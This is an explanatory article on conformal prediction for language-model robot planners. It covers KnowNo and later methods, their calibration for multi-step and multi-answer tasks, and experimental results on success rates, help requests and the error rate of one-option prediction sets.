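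Statisticians developed APS because coverage under the plain score is uneven. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the plain score produces the smallest sets on average, but tends to give too little coverage to hard groups of cases and too much to easy ones. Ren and colleagues add that the sets are the smallest possible only if the model's probabilities match the true ones. Vovk gives the example of a predictor that errs on 10% of men and 0% of women. With equal numbers of each, the average error rate is 5%, which hides the difference between the two groups. A developer can correct this for groups named in advance by computing a separate tau for each, provided each group has enough calibration cases.

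No method can usefully guarantee coverage of 1 − alpha for every individual input. Vovk proved that if inputs practically never repeat, a method with this guarantee would have to include each option in its set with probability at least 1 − alpha. With five options and a target error rate of 15%, the average set would hold at least 4.25 options, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

APS tends to spread coverage more evenly than other methods, according to *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, but it can err in the opposite direction by covering large sets too often. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports that when APS produced sets of more than 100 labels, they contained the right one 97% of the time, against a target of 90%. Since the overall average was still 90%, smaller sets must have fallen short. For a system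 that acts alone when the set has one label, a shortfall among small sets is more dangerous than one among large sets. The paper's method, RAPS, adds a penalty term to the score, and it spread coverage more evenly in the paper's tests.

KnowNo and *From Debate to Decision* both use the plain score. *From Debate to Decision* considered a cumulative score but rejected it because a single cut-off on each option's probability is easier to interpret. For example, a person can check why the robot asked about the metal bowl by comparing 0.41 with 0.40.

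### From coverage to finished tasks

Coverage measures how often the set contains the right option, but a robot's owner wants to know how often the robot completes its task. For tasks with a single decision, Ren and colleagues link the two by assuming that the person always picks the right option when the robot shows it. The robot then carries out the right option whenever the set contains it, alone or among others. The share of tasks completed therefore equals coverage, and if the developer has calibrated at the stricter level, it is at least 1 − alpha with 99% confidence in the calibration set.

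If people sometimes choose the wrong bowl, fewer tasks succeed, but coverage stays the same. Ren and colleagues add that for a task to succeed, the text given to the model must also describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it has chosen. If the robot picks "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and then drops the bowl, the task fails but still counts as covered.

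### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks require a series of decisions. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm sorts three toy food items onto two plates according to a person's tastes, and the model plans each move after seeing the result of the last. If the prediction set at each of three steps had an independent 15% chance of leaving out the right option, the robot would complete only 61% of its tasks.

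The developer could lower alpha to 5% for each step, so that the three risks add up to no more than 15%. But this is stricter than necessary if the misses tend to occur in the same difficult tasks. Exchangeability is also a problem, because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first, so the steps are not separate draws from one source.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole task as one case, because tasks are exchangeable even if the steps within them are not. They base each calibration task's score on the lowest probability that the right option received at any step. If the right options had probabilities of 0.92, 0.71 and 0.88, they use 0.71. As before, they subtract this value from one to get the score, sort the scores, and convert the one at rank k into tau.

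Suppose nine calibration tasks gave the same nine numbers as in the table of calibration cases, so that tau is again 0.40. In principle, the prediction set now consists of whole sequences of options. With five options and three steps there are 125 of them, and a sequence belongs to the set if its lowest probability is at least 0.40. The robot cannot build this set when it starts, because it has not yet seen the later steps. But it doesn't have to, since

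min(p1, p2, …, pT) ≥ tau exactly when p1 ≥ tau, p2 ≥ tau, … and pT ≥ tau

The lowest of several numbers reaches 0.40 only if all of them do. The robot can therefore apply the same tau at each step as it comes, keeping only the options that reach it, and end up with exactly the sequences the full calculation would keep.

For example, the right options in a new three-step task might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.43 and 0.81, with a wrong option at 0.52 in the second step. The robot acts at the first step, asks a human to choose between two options at the second, and acts at the third. The lowest probability of a right option, 0.43, meets the threshold, so the right sequence is covered and the task succeeds. If the wrong option at the second step had been at 0.57 and the right one at 0.38, the robot would have acted on the wrong one and failed the task.

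Scoring tasks by the product of the probabilities in the sequence would not work in real time, because whether an option at 0.43 belonged to the set would depend on steps the robot had not reached.

In the calibration tasks, every step follows from correct earlier steps, but a robot in use can make a mistake and end up in a situation unlike any of them. Ren and colleagues argue that this happens only after the task has failed. As long as each set contains the right option and the person picks it when asked, the robot stays on the correct path, where the calibration applies. The task counts as failed at the first set that leaves out the right option, so later mistakes in that task do not raise the failure count.

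The guarantee covers the whole task, so a user who sets alpha at 15% accepts that 15 tasks in 100 may fail, however many steps they have. This requires a lower tau than a single step would need, because the lowest of several probabilities is usually lower than one picked at random. Longer tasks are more likely to include a low probability, so they tend to produce larger sets and more questions at every step, including the easy ones.

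### When more than one option would do

The calculation so far assumes that each case has exactly one right option. But if someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either will do. For such cases, Ren and colleagues require only that the set contain at least one acceptable option. In each calibration case, they treat the acceptable option to which the model gave the highest probability as the right one, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The resulting sets contain the highest-probability acceptable option at the guaranteed rate, which is enough to complete the task.

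When two options are both acceptable, marking the more probable one as right can reduce the number of questions the robot asks. If the Coke has a probability of 0.48 and the Sprite 0.44, a developer who marked the Sprite as right would record a worse score than necessary, and enough such cases would lower tau and let more options exceed it. Even if the developer marks the Coke, both drinks exceed a tau of 0.40, so the robot asks a question whose answer makes no difference. The rule cannot distinguish two good options from a good one and a bad one, because it only checks whether each probability exceeds the threshold.

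In tasks with several steps, the acceptable options at each step depend on what the robot has already done. For example, a robot told to pick up three blocks can take them in any of six orders, which form a tree of choices. Ren and colleagues reduce this tree to one path by following the most probable acceptable option at each step. They then score the path by the lowest probability along it, as before.

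When a task takes several steps, the guarantee restricts which option the person can choose. For a single decision, any acceptable choice completes the task. Over several steps, if a Coke and a Sprite are both acceptable and the model ranks the Coke higher, a person who picks the Sprite puts the robot on a sequence of steps that was not scored during calibration, and the guarantee no longer covers the later steps. The robot therefore lists its options in order of probability, and the person has to pick the highest-ranked acceptable one, even if they would prefer another.

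### Stopping at the first one-option set

Some systems can revisit the same decision. The three models in *From Debate to Decision* debate for four rounds, and their pooled probabilities change from one round to the next. The developers compute a separate tau for each round, so the guarantee holds for any round they fix in advance. Across all benchmarks and rounds, coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% for a target of 95%.

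Stopping as soon as a round produces a one-option set would save time. The paper tests this policy too, but claims no guarantee for it, because the content of the sets then decides which round counts. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 questions, two rounds and an alpha of 10%. After the first round, 50 questions have one-option sets, of which ten are wrong, and the other 50 have larger sets that all contain the right answer. Coverage is 90%. In the second round, the models correct the ten wrong answers but arrive at wrong one-option sets for ten of the 50 questions that were still open. Coverage is again 90%. Stopping at the first one-option set would keep the ten wrong sets from each round, so coverage would fall to 80%.

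A system that stops at the first one-option set never reaches the corrections. It keeps the ten wrong answers from the first round and adds ten from the second, so its final sets contain the right answer for only 80 of 100 questions. With more rounds, the miss rate can keep rising, up to the number of rounds times alpha, which is 20% for four rounds at 5%.

Results on the paper's engineering questions suggest that late stops can be worse. Coverage at the four fixed rounds stayed between 93.8% and 95.5%. But the system answered only 70% of questions correctly when it first reached a one-option set in the last round, compared with 96.9% when it reached one in the first round. The last-round figure comes from only about ten questions, so it is weak evidence on its own.

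*From Debate to Decision* names two possible remedies: calibrating all the rounds together, or using sequential methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the debate stops. A simple form of joint calibration would run each of the four rounds at an alpha of 1.25%, so that the risks add up to 5%. KnowNo's sequence score would also work. The developer would run all four rounds on every calibration question, record the lowest probability the right answer received in any round, and compute one tau for the whole debate. For at least 95% of new questions, the right answer would then be in the set at every round, including the one where the system stops. Either remedy lowers tau, so fewer questions would reach a one-option set early, which reduces the benefit of early stopping.

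The same problem can arise without a debate. A robot might reshuffle its list and ask the model again whenever two bowls remain, stopping once an order leaves only one bowl above the threshold. It would also be choosing when to stop by looking at the set.

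## How well has the rule worked on robots?

Even when the prediction set contains the right bowl, a robot can misjudge where the bowl is or drop it on the way to the microwave. The robot's owner may also tire of its questions. Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm and three physical robots. All the physical trials used PaLM-2L as the language model.

For each experiment, Ren and colleagues listed the possible objects, goals and instructions, and drew 400 calibration scenarios from them at random. They drew the test scenarios from the same source, so exchangeability held by design. They also assumed that the person always answers the robot's questions correctly. A real household may not meet either condition, so these trials show how well the rule works when its assumptions hold.

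"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with five other methods. Simple Set adds options to the set until their combined probability reaches the user's target success level, and Ensemble Set does the same with answer frequencies from 20 queries. Prompt Set asks the model which options might be correct, and Binary asks it to label its plan "Certain" or "Uncertain". No Help always carries out the most probable option. Of the five, only Simple Set and Ensemble Set let the user choose a success level, and neither guarantees it.

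### Blocks and bowls in simulation

The simulated table always held three blocks and three bowls. Ren and colleagues ran separate tests for instructions that were unclear about which object was meant (attribute), how many objects to move (numeric) or where to put them (spatial).

At the 85% target, KnowNo asked for help on only 18% of attribute instructions but on most of the other instructions. Much of this difference is probably because a model can work out from general knowledge that a receptacle is a bowl, but not which side of the bowl someone prefers.

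Each method had 200 trials in each setting. KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the 85% target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not consistently reach the target, and the three methods without an adjustable level were even further from it. The other methods' success rates moved further from the target as the instructions became more ambiguous.

Ren and colleagues then varied KnowNo's target error level from 25% to 1% to see how much help each level of success required. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. The difference was larger when instructions were more ambiguous. Simple Set asks many unnecessary questions because, at an 85% target success level, it acts alone only if one option scores at least 0.85.

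### Sorting food and working in a kitchen

The first physical experiment was the food-sorting task, in which each trial used three of 28 toy items. The prompt gave only ten of the simulated person's preferences, including that they liked pears but disliked peaches, so the model had to guess where an orange belonged. The target was 75% success over the whole task.

In the second, a mobile robot stood at an office kitchen counter with three objects on it. It received seven types of instruction, all equally likely. Some were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", and some left out a detail, such as which drawer the Coke should go in. Others were potentially unsafe or required the robot to work out what "it" referred to. For two of the seven types, any of several objects would do, so asking which one could not improve the result. The target was 85%.

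The table separates plan success (the system chose the right actions) from task success (the robot also carried them out).

| Experiment | Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
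| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

The two set-based methods have equal plan success because Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set in simulation to match KnowNo. The comparison therefore shows how many questions each method needs for the same result. To match KnowNo, they had to lower Simple Set's nominal success level to 58% for sorting and 76% for the kitchen. At a nominal 75%, Simple Set asked for help in 87% of sorting steps. Without calibration data, a user of Simple Set would not know to choose 58%.

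KnowNo met its target for plans in both experiments, but the sorting result is only weak confirmation. Each method had only 50 trials, so a measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 86%.

The robot still asked for help in 92% of Ren and colleagues' sorting trials, so a person could have left it unattended in only about one trial in twelve. It asked for help on 58% of steps, and each task had three steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one question per task would be 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%, which is close to the observed rate.

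Many of these questions concerned choices the robot would have got right alone. With No Help, all of the model's best guesses were right in 41% of sorting tasks, but KnowNo completed only 8% of trials without asking. If the model guessed equally well in both sets of trials, KnowNo asked at least one question in a third of all trials even though every best guess was right. The same calculation for the kitchen gives 29%. Some of these questions were still sensible, since a robot that guesses the right drawer by luck can't know beforehand that its guess is right.

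Ren and colleagues also tested a robot with two arms, each able to reach only part of a table. Someone might ask for the mango without saying which side they were standing on, and the robot needed to know this to choose the right arm. Every instruction was ambiguous in this way, so the rule had little opportunity to save anyone work. With a target success rate of 85%, the robot's plans succeeded 84% of the time, and it asked for help in 92% of cases. In ten physical trials, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

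### When the plan is right and the robot fails

In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded, nine percentage points below the 85% the user had asked for. This gap does not break the guarantee, which assumes that the robot can carry out its chosen action, but it matters to an owner, who sees only whether the task was done.

The robot completed about 87% of the tasks it had planned correctly (0.76 / 0.87). To finish 85% of tasks at that rate, it would need the right plan in about 97% of cases. A user could compensate by lowering the target error level from 15% to 3%, but the robot would then ask more questions without getting any better at gripping objects.

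The robots would probably have failed to carry out actions more often without some help from the researchers. In the sorting task, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided placing such items together. In the kitchen, a learned control system called RT-1 handled most movements. For some harder tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers scripted the robot's movements and assumed that the robot had the objects' locations.

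If a detector mistakes peanut butter for a meat patty, the language model may be confident and wrong, and its probabilities cannot reflect the detector's error. Calibration could account for such errors if the developer collected the calibration cases with the same detector and labelled the right option according to what was on the table. The guarantee would then cover perception errors, but the threshold would fall and the robot would ask more often.

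### Asking too much and acting too soon

A robot with a good success rate and a moderate help rate may still ask at the wrong moments. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) introduced two measures of this. The over-ask rate is the share of clear instructions on which the system is uncertain. The over-step rate is the share of the system's confident decisions that are wrong.

In one test, KnowNo used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 written kitchen instructions of the same types that Ren and colleagues used, and it asked for help on 72% of them. Asking about only the ambiguous instructions would have given a rate of 68.5%, since the reported percentages imply that 137 were ambiguous. KnowNo also asked about 30 of the 63 clear instructions, an over-ask rate of 47.6%, so it must have acted without asking on 23 of the ambiguous ones.

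Liang and colleagues' own method gives the model examples of good reasoning before it decides. To prepare these examples, a person marks the valid options for 400 tasks, and the model explains why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt, and the model then reasons about the new case.

After this step, the calibrated version of the system reads the probability of each letter and applies a conformal threshold, as KnowNo does. The direct version has the model write out the valid options, with no threshold or guarantee. The table gives results with GPT-4 Turbo on a second set of 200 instructions, which included more safety hazards. The target for the calibrated methods was 85%. An "exact set" contains all the valid options and no others.

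| Method | Success | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Over-step rate | Exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 93.0% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% | 73.5% |

Better reasoning removed most of KnowNo's unnecessary questions while keeping the success rate above the target. The direct version, which used the same model without calibration, did even better on every measure except the help rate, so calibration made the model's answers less precise. A lower help rate is not always an improvement.

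One likely reason is that a single threshold has to serve both clear and ambiguous instructions. Suppose someone asks for "that soda" and wants the Sprite, but the model gives the Coke a probability of 0.80 and the Sprite 0.15. If enough calibration cases look like this, the threshold, tau, falls to 0.15. The robot will then ask about a perfectly clear instruction whenever the second most likely option reaches 0.16. Liang and colleagues point to a related weakness in the letter probabilities, which treat the options as mutually exclusive even when several are valid. They tried calibrating on whole sets of valid options, but the resulting prediction sets were too large to be useful.

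The case for calibration is stronger with a weaker model. When Liang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5, Prompt Set's success fell from 82.5% to 69.5%, and another uncalibrated prompting method fell from 85.5% to 44%. KnowNo stayed at 84.5% because it asked for help on 94% of instructions. The calibrated version of introspective planning reached 85% with a help rate of 71.5%. The direct version reached 91%, so a prompt with good examples can also work well with a weaker model, but the user can't set its success rate in advance.

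A further test used only safety-critical instructions, such as choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave. KnowNo succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 45% to 55% for the other prompting methods. But 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets included a potentially unsafe option, so it would often have asked a person to choose from a list that included the metal bowl. For the direct version of introspective planning, the figure was 6%.

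Liang and colleagues ran these experiments on a laptop, using written scenes and no robot, so "success" means that the system's set of options contained the action the person intended. The results don't measure how well detectors or grippers work. The direct method cost about twice as much to run as KnowNo ($9.80 against $4.80 for the first set of instructions) because its prompts and answers were longer.

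### Checking whether an action is possible

A language model may propose picking up a coffee cup simply because the person mentioned one, although there is no cup on the counter. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, multiply each letter's probability by a score for whether the action is possible. They tried three such scores:

- The context score is one if every object in the proposed action is on the robot's list of detected objects, and zero otherwise.
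- The perception score is the average probability that a vision model gives those objects in the camera image.
- The prompt score comes from asking the language model whether the action is "possible and safe", and reading the probability of "True".

In the example of the two bowls, suppose the prompt score for safety is 0.95 for microwaving the plastic bowl and 0.05 for the metal one. The products are 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.46 and 0.41 × 0.05 = 0.02. At a threshold of 0.30, only the plastic bowl is left, so the robot acts without asking. This is the right result if the person forgot to specify the safe bowl. But the safety score can also keep the robot from asking what the person wants. If their lunch is in the metal bowl, the robot will heat an empty plastic one.

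Mullen and Manocha used GPT-4 on the simulated table tasks and the kitchen tasks from KnowNo. In the table tasks, the context score reduced the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%. In the kitchen tasks, the context and prompt scores together reduced it from 63% to 42% at a planning success rate of 70%.

These success rates are lower than most owners would accept, and they are not guaranteed, because Mullen and Manocha compared help rates at equal success across many thresholds instead of calibrating one in advance. A developer could still calibrate a threshold for the multiplied scores, since the conformal calculation works with any score. The help rates also count only sets with more than one option. A system that follows the rule would have to ask about empty sets too, and multiplying scores by a number below one makes those more likely.

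The physical trials did not test the hardest part of the robot's work, picking up objects. The researchers had no suitable robot with an arm, so a wheeled TurtleBot drove to the chosen object and a person put it in the robot's basket. A trial counted as a success if the robot chose the right actions, came within a metre of the target and faced it.

For most trials, the program received a correct list of the objects present. In 20 scenarios, Mullen and Manocha instead used a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to describe the scene. In four of these, the model listed objects that were not there. The perception score was very useful for screening out these nonexistent objects, although the context score generally worked better when the object list was reliable.

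They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on examples of the task, to write the option lists for the simulated table. The help rate rose by 14% on average, largely because the model did worse on kinds of ambiguity missing from its training examples. *CoFineLLM* (2025), however, reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help after fine-tuning that takes the conformal step into account.

With a team of robots, more decisions can go wrong. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a planner called S-ATLAS, which gives each robot its own language model. Each model chooses its robot's next action when it is confident enough and seeks help otherwise. The user sets a success rate for the whole mission, but that rate again holds only if the robots carry out their plans successfully. If four robots each took three actions,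 and each action had an independent 97% chance of being completed, all twelve would succeed only 69% of the time.

### Choosing between movements

KnowNo chooses between written plans and leaves the movements to another program, which may be unable to perform them. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, include that program's abilities in the choice. Their robot arm has a control policy, a program trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Before the robot acts, the system does the following:

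1. The policy generates ten possible movement sequences.
2. A second model predicts what the cameras would show after each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole."
4. The system merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds "none of the above".
5. A vision-language model gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold selects the prediction set.

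If the set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the system treats the policy as unable to do the task, and a person takes over the controls. The recorded corrections are then used to train the policy further.

Yuan and colleagues found that their model was too confident when the policy offered too little variety. Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. The model tends to choose that hole and overlook the possibility that the person is left-handed. The researchers therefore have it list the possible intentions first, estimate how likely each one is, and score the options separately for each:

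p(option) = Σ p(option | intention) × p(intention)

If the model assigns a 20% chance to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" now receives about 0.20, because none of the movements would suit a left-handed person. That is above a threshold of 0.15, so the robot would ask.

Yuan and colleagues also calibrate differently from KnowNo when several options are acceptable. KnowNo uses the acceptable option with the highest probability, so the set needs to contain only one acceptable option. Yuan and colleagues use the one with the lowest probability because they want the set to contain every acceptable option. This lowers the threshold and leads to more questions, but it makes the robot less likely to guess at a preference the person has not stated.

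The tests covered one simulated task and two physical ones: placing a cup in one of two bins, and inserting a table leg into one of two holes. The method reached its 85% target on all three tasks and balanced coverage against the number of questions better than the alternatives did. Having the model reason step by step before stating its probabilities worked badly, and in some cases the system asked a question on nearly every instruction.

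These results come from only 80 calibration cases, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and 40 test cases. By the Beta formula for coverage, a calibration set of this size typically gives coverage within about four percentage points of the average. Testing on 40 cases adds about six points of uncertainty.

In the cup task, choosing between predicted outcomes without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points on clear instructions, but by only 15 on ambiguous ones. Adding the conformal threshold and questions to a human raised success on ambiguous instructions by another 15 points, or three trials out of 20.

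Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of steps in which a person had to control the robot. In the cup task, it was 6%, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered a request. For the table leg, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. A spoken question counted as one step of human effort, however long it took to answer. This is reasonable if the person is already beside the robot, but less so if they have to come back from another room to answer.

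### Searching without asking anyone

A robot can also use a conformal threshold to discard options without involving a person. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for an object such as a chair. At each step, GPT-5 Nano scores the directions the robot could move. The robot discards those that score below the threshold and takes the best one left, even if several remain. If none remains, it goes back and tries a direction it had skipped.

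The calibration uses KnowNo's method for tasks with several steps. For each of 500 simulated searches, the researchers rate every successful route by its lowest-scoring move and keep the highest of these ratings. With a target error level of 30%, this gives a threshold of 0.06, so the robot discards only the least promising directions.

In 200 simulated searches in each of two collections of homes, the threshold raised the success rate from 81% to 86% in one and from 68.5% to 77% in the other. On a physical robot in two apartments, success rose from 16 to 20 of 24 searches (66.7% to 83.3%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The robot's average distance travelled fell from 9.0 to 6.3 metres.

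With the threshold, every success rate was above the guaranteed minimum of 70% in simulation and 55% on the physical robot. One reason is that the robot can often reverse a bad decision in a search. It can leave a room it entered by mistake, whereas KnowNo's robot cannot undo the damage if it microwaves the metal bowl and starts a fire. Results from searches are therefore weak evidence about how safe it is to act on a one-option set.

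The robot's success also depended heavily on what it could see. Lowering the simulated camera from 90 to 45 centimetres reduced success from 86% to 67%, and narrowing its field of view from 131 to 69 degrees reduced it to 40%. Both losses are much larger than the five points gained from the threshold. The threshold stayed the same in these tests, although moving the camera changes the scores, which requires a new calibration.

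### How current are the models?

None of these experiments used a leading language model of autumn 2026. The physical trials of KnowNo used PaLM-2L from 2023, and Mullen and Manocha used GPT-4. The 2026 systems rely on small, fast models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano. Yuan and colleagues used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash to describe the predicted outcomes, but used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the decision because its interface provided the token probabilities they needed for some comparisons.

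The control policy in Yuan and colleagues' trials was a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by gradually refining random noise. They note that a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, could replace it, provided the model can generate varied movements for the same situation.

Newer models would probably ask fewer unnecessary questions. On Liang and colleagues' instructions with added safety hazards, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo lowered KnowNo's over-ask rate from 88.5% to 51.3% but raised its over-step rate from 27.3% to 35.3%. The 27.3% figure comes from only about a dozen confident decisions, so the increase may be due to chance. Still, a stronger model can meet the same coverage target while acting alone more often, without being more reliable when it does.

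## When the set has one option, how often is that option right?

In Liang and colleagues' test with added safety hazards, KnowNo came close to its 85% success target, yet about 35% of its confident decisions, those with only one option in the set, were wrong. Anyone who lets a robot act alone needs to know this error rate, and the conformal guarantee limits it only loosely.

### The limit that coverage implies

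A prediction set misses the right option if it is empty, if it holds one wrong option, or if it holds several options that are all wrong. On average, these misses make up no more than alpha of all cases:

P(empty) + P(one option, wrong) + P(several options, all wrong) ≤ alpha

No share can be negative, so wrong one-option sets make up at most alpha of all cases. Dividing by the share of cases that produce a one-option set gives the error rate among them:

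error rate among one-option sets ≤ alpha / P(one option)

If alpha is 10% and 60% of cases produce a one-option set, the error rate for unaided actions can be at most 16.7%. The invented robot that was right on 50 of its 60 unaided instructions had exactly this error rate. If only 20% of cases produce a one-option set, the limit is 50%. If 10% or fewer do, the limit is 100%, so every unaided action could be wrong without violating the guarantee. KnowNo acted alone on 22.5% of instructions in Liang and colleagues' test, so a target error level of 15% gives a limit of 67%.

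The limit is therefore weakest for a system that rarely acts alone, although such a system may look the most cautious. Lowering alpha doesn't always tighten the limit, because it lowers the threshold and lets more runners-up into the sets. If halving alpha leaves fewer than half as many one-option sets, the limit goes up.

When there are only two options, the error rate follows exactly. A set with both options can't miss, so every miss is either an empty set or a wrong one-option set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove that

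error rate among one-option sets = (alpha − P(empty)) / P(one option)

With more than two options, the right-hand side is only an upper limit, because larger sets can also miss the right answer. The equality also assumes an idealized setting where the method breaks ties at random and receives the right answer to each case before the next one arrives. If the threshold is computed only once, the formula needs a correction for the possibility that the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say that earlier papers left this correction out.

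A developer can estimate this error rate without knowing the right answers for the new cases. For example, if a method with an alpha of 10% produces 20 empty sets and 600 one-option sets on 1,000 new two-option cases, about 100 of the 1,000 sets should lack the right answer. The 20 empty sets are among those 100, so about 80 of the 600 one-option sets (13.3%) should be wrong. Repeating the calculation for many values of alpha shows which combinations of error rate and help rate are available. Some combinations may be unavailable. On one small data set, a simple classifier produced one-option sets in at most about 40% of cases at any alpha.

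A method that produces more one-option sets lowers the upper limit on their error rate, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* raises the share of one-option sets while guaranteeing only average coverage, so the additional one-option sets could be wrong more often than the others.

### Early results on exam questions

The limit describes the worst case, so we need experiments to find out how often one-option sets are right in practice. Kumar, Lu and colleagues made an early measurement with LLaMA-13B in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023). They used four-option questions from 16 subjects in the MMLU benchmark and read the probability of each letter, as KnowNo does. They averaged the probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example. For each subject, they randomly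 split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times.

At an alpha of 10%, the model's top answer was right more often in every subject when the prediction set was smaller. In most subjects, one-option sets were right close to 90% of the time, well above the model's overall accuracy. Their error rate was therefore near alpha, although the guarantee allows a much higher one.

The model's probabilities may have helped, since they were fairly accurate before any conformal step. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 1 percentage point in high school biology to 7 in marketing, though the gap was much larger at some confidence levels.

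Kumar and colleagues concluded that developers can use set size to filter out unreliable answers, for example by sending uncertain disease-screening results to a person. With LLaMA-13B, however, the filter would have removed most answers in the harder subjects. The average set held 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. At an average of 3.7, at most about one set in ten could have had a single option, and only if all the others had four.

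### Three models and ten options

*From Debate to Decision* reports on stronger models and many more questions. In round 0, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer each question separately. In each of three further rounds, every model receives a summary of the others' latest reasoning and probabilities, then answers again. The models state their probabilities as text, and the program averages them with equal weights. If the program can't read a model's probabilities, which happened in 0.77% of responses, it gives every option the same probability.

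The questions came from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, supplied 8,312 questions in eight subjects. LogiQA supplied 8,678 logical reasoning questions, and GPQA Extended supplied 546 graduate-level science questions, both with four options per question. The researchers used half the questions in each subject or benchmark for calibration and half for testing.

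The table compares the limit with the results for round 0 at an alpha of 5%. Round 0 comes before any debate, so the system hasn't yet decided when to stop.

| Questions | One-option sets | Limit on their error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 74.9% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Economics | 52.1% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| Physics | 47.8% | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| Chemistry | 43.3% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
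| Psychology | 39.6% | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| Engineering | 26.8% | 18.7% | 3.1% |
| Health | 20.3% | 24.6% | 8.4% |
| GPQA Extended | 17.6% | 28.4% | 4.2% |
| LogiQA | 14.6% | 34.2% | 9.0% |
| Law | 1.5% | None (above 100%) | 0% |

In physics, 98.4% of the one-option sets were right, so their error rate was less than a sixth of the limit. The published percentages imply that about 311 of the 650 test questions had one-option sets, and about five of these were wrong. Overall coverage was 95.1%, so about 32 sets lacked the right answer. The other 27 were larger sets, which go to a person who could still catch the error. About 8% of the larger sets lacked the right answer.

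The pattern is reversed on LogiQA. Overall coverage was almost the same, at 95.2%, but 9.0% of the one-option sets were wrong, while only about 4% of the larger sets lacked the right answer. A user who set alpha at 5% and expected 5% of the model's unaided answers to be wrong would have seen nearly twice as many errors. The 9.0% figure comes from more than 600 one-option sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The user could not have predicted from coverage alone which of the two patterns would occur.

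The perfect score in law comes from only eight questions. Even if the true error rate were 31%, all eight answers would be right about one time in twenty.

Doubling alpha to 10% raised the share of one-option sets in physics from 47.8% to 69.2%, and their error rate from 1.6% to 7.8%. All the earlier one-option sets remained, because the higher threshold only removed runners-up from other sets. The increase therefore came from about 139 additional questions. The single option was wrong on about 30 of these, an error rate of 22%, compared with 7.8% across all one-option sets.

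In health, the stricter alpha of 5% gave no visible benefit over 10%. At 10%, half the sets had one option, and 92.7% of these were right. At 5%, only a fifth had one option, and 91.6% of these were right. The limit on the error rate also rose from 19.8% to 24.6% at the stricter setting.

At an alpha of 1%, nearly every one-option set in round 0 contained the right answer, including 99.7% of those in mathematics. But these sets were common only in mathematics, where 46.2% of questions had one, compared with 16.1% in economics, none in law, and below 8% in the other subjects.

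Debate then made the sets larger in most subjects at this level. As the models grew more confident, they gave the right answer almost no probability on questions they got wrong. A few such calibration questions were enough to push tau close to zero. In chemistry, the average set grew from 7.08 options to 8.26.

### Stopping at agreement or at one option

A common rule is to stop a debate between models when they all agree. *From Debate to Decision* compares this with stopping at the first one-option set, a policy with no coverage guarantee.

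The table shows the results at an alpha of 5%. Both accuracy columns exclude questions on which the system stopped only in the last round. The last two columns report a separate check on the final round. They show the share of questions on which all three models ended up agreeing that the rule would still have sent to a person, because the prediction set had more than one option.

| Questions | Reached a one-option set | Right, stopping at one option | Right, stopping at agreement | Unanimous wrong answers flagged | Unanimous right answers flagged |
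|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 78.8% | 96.8% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
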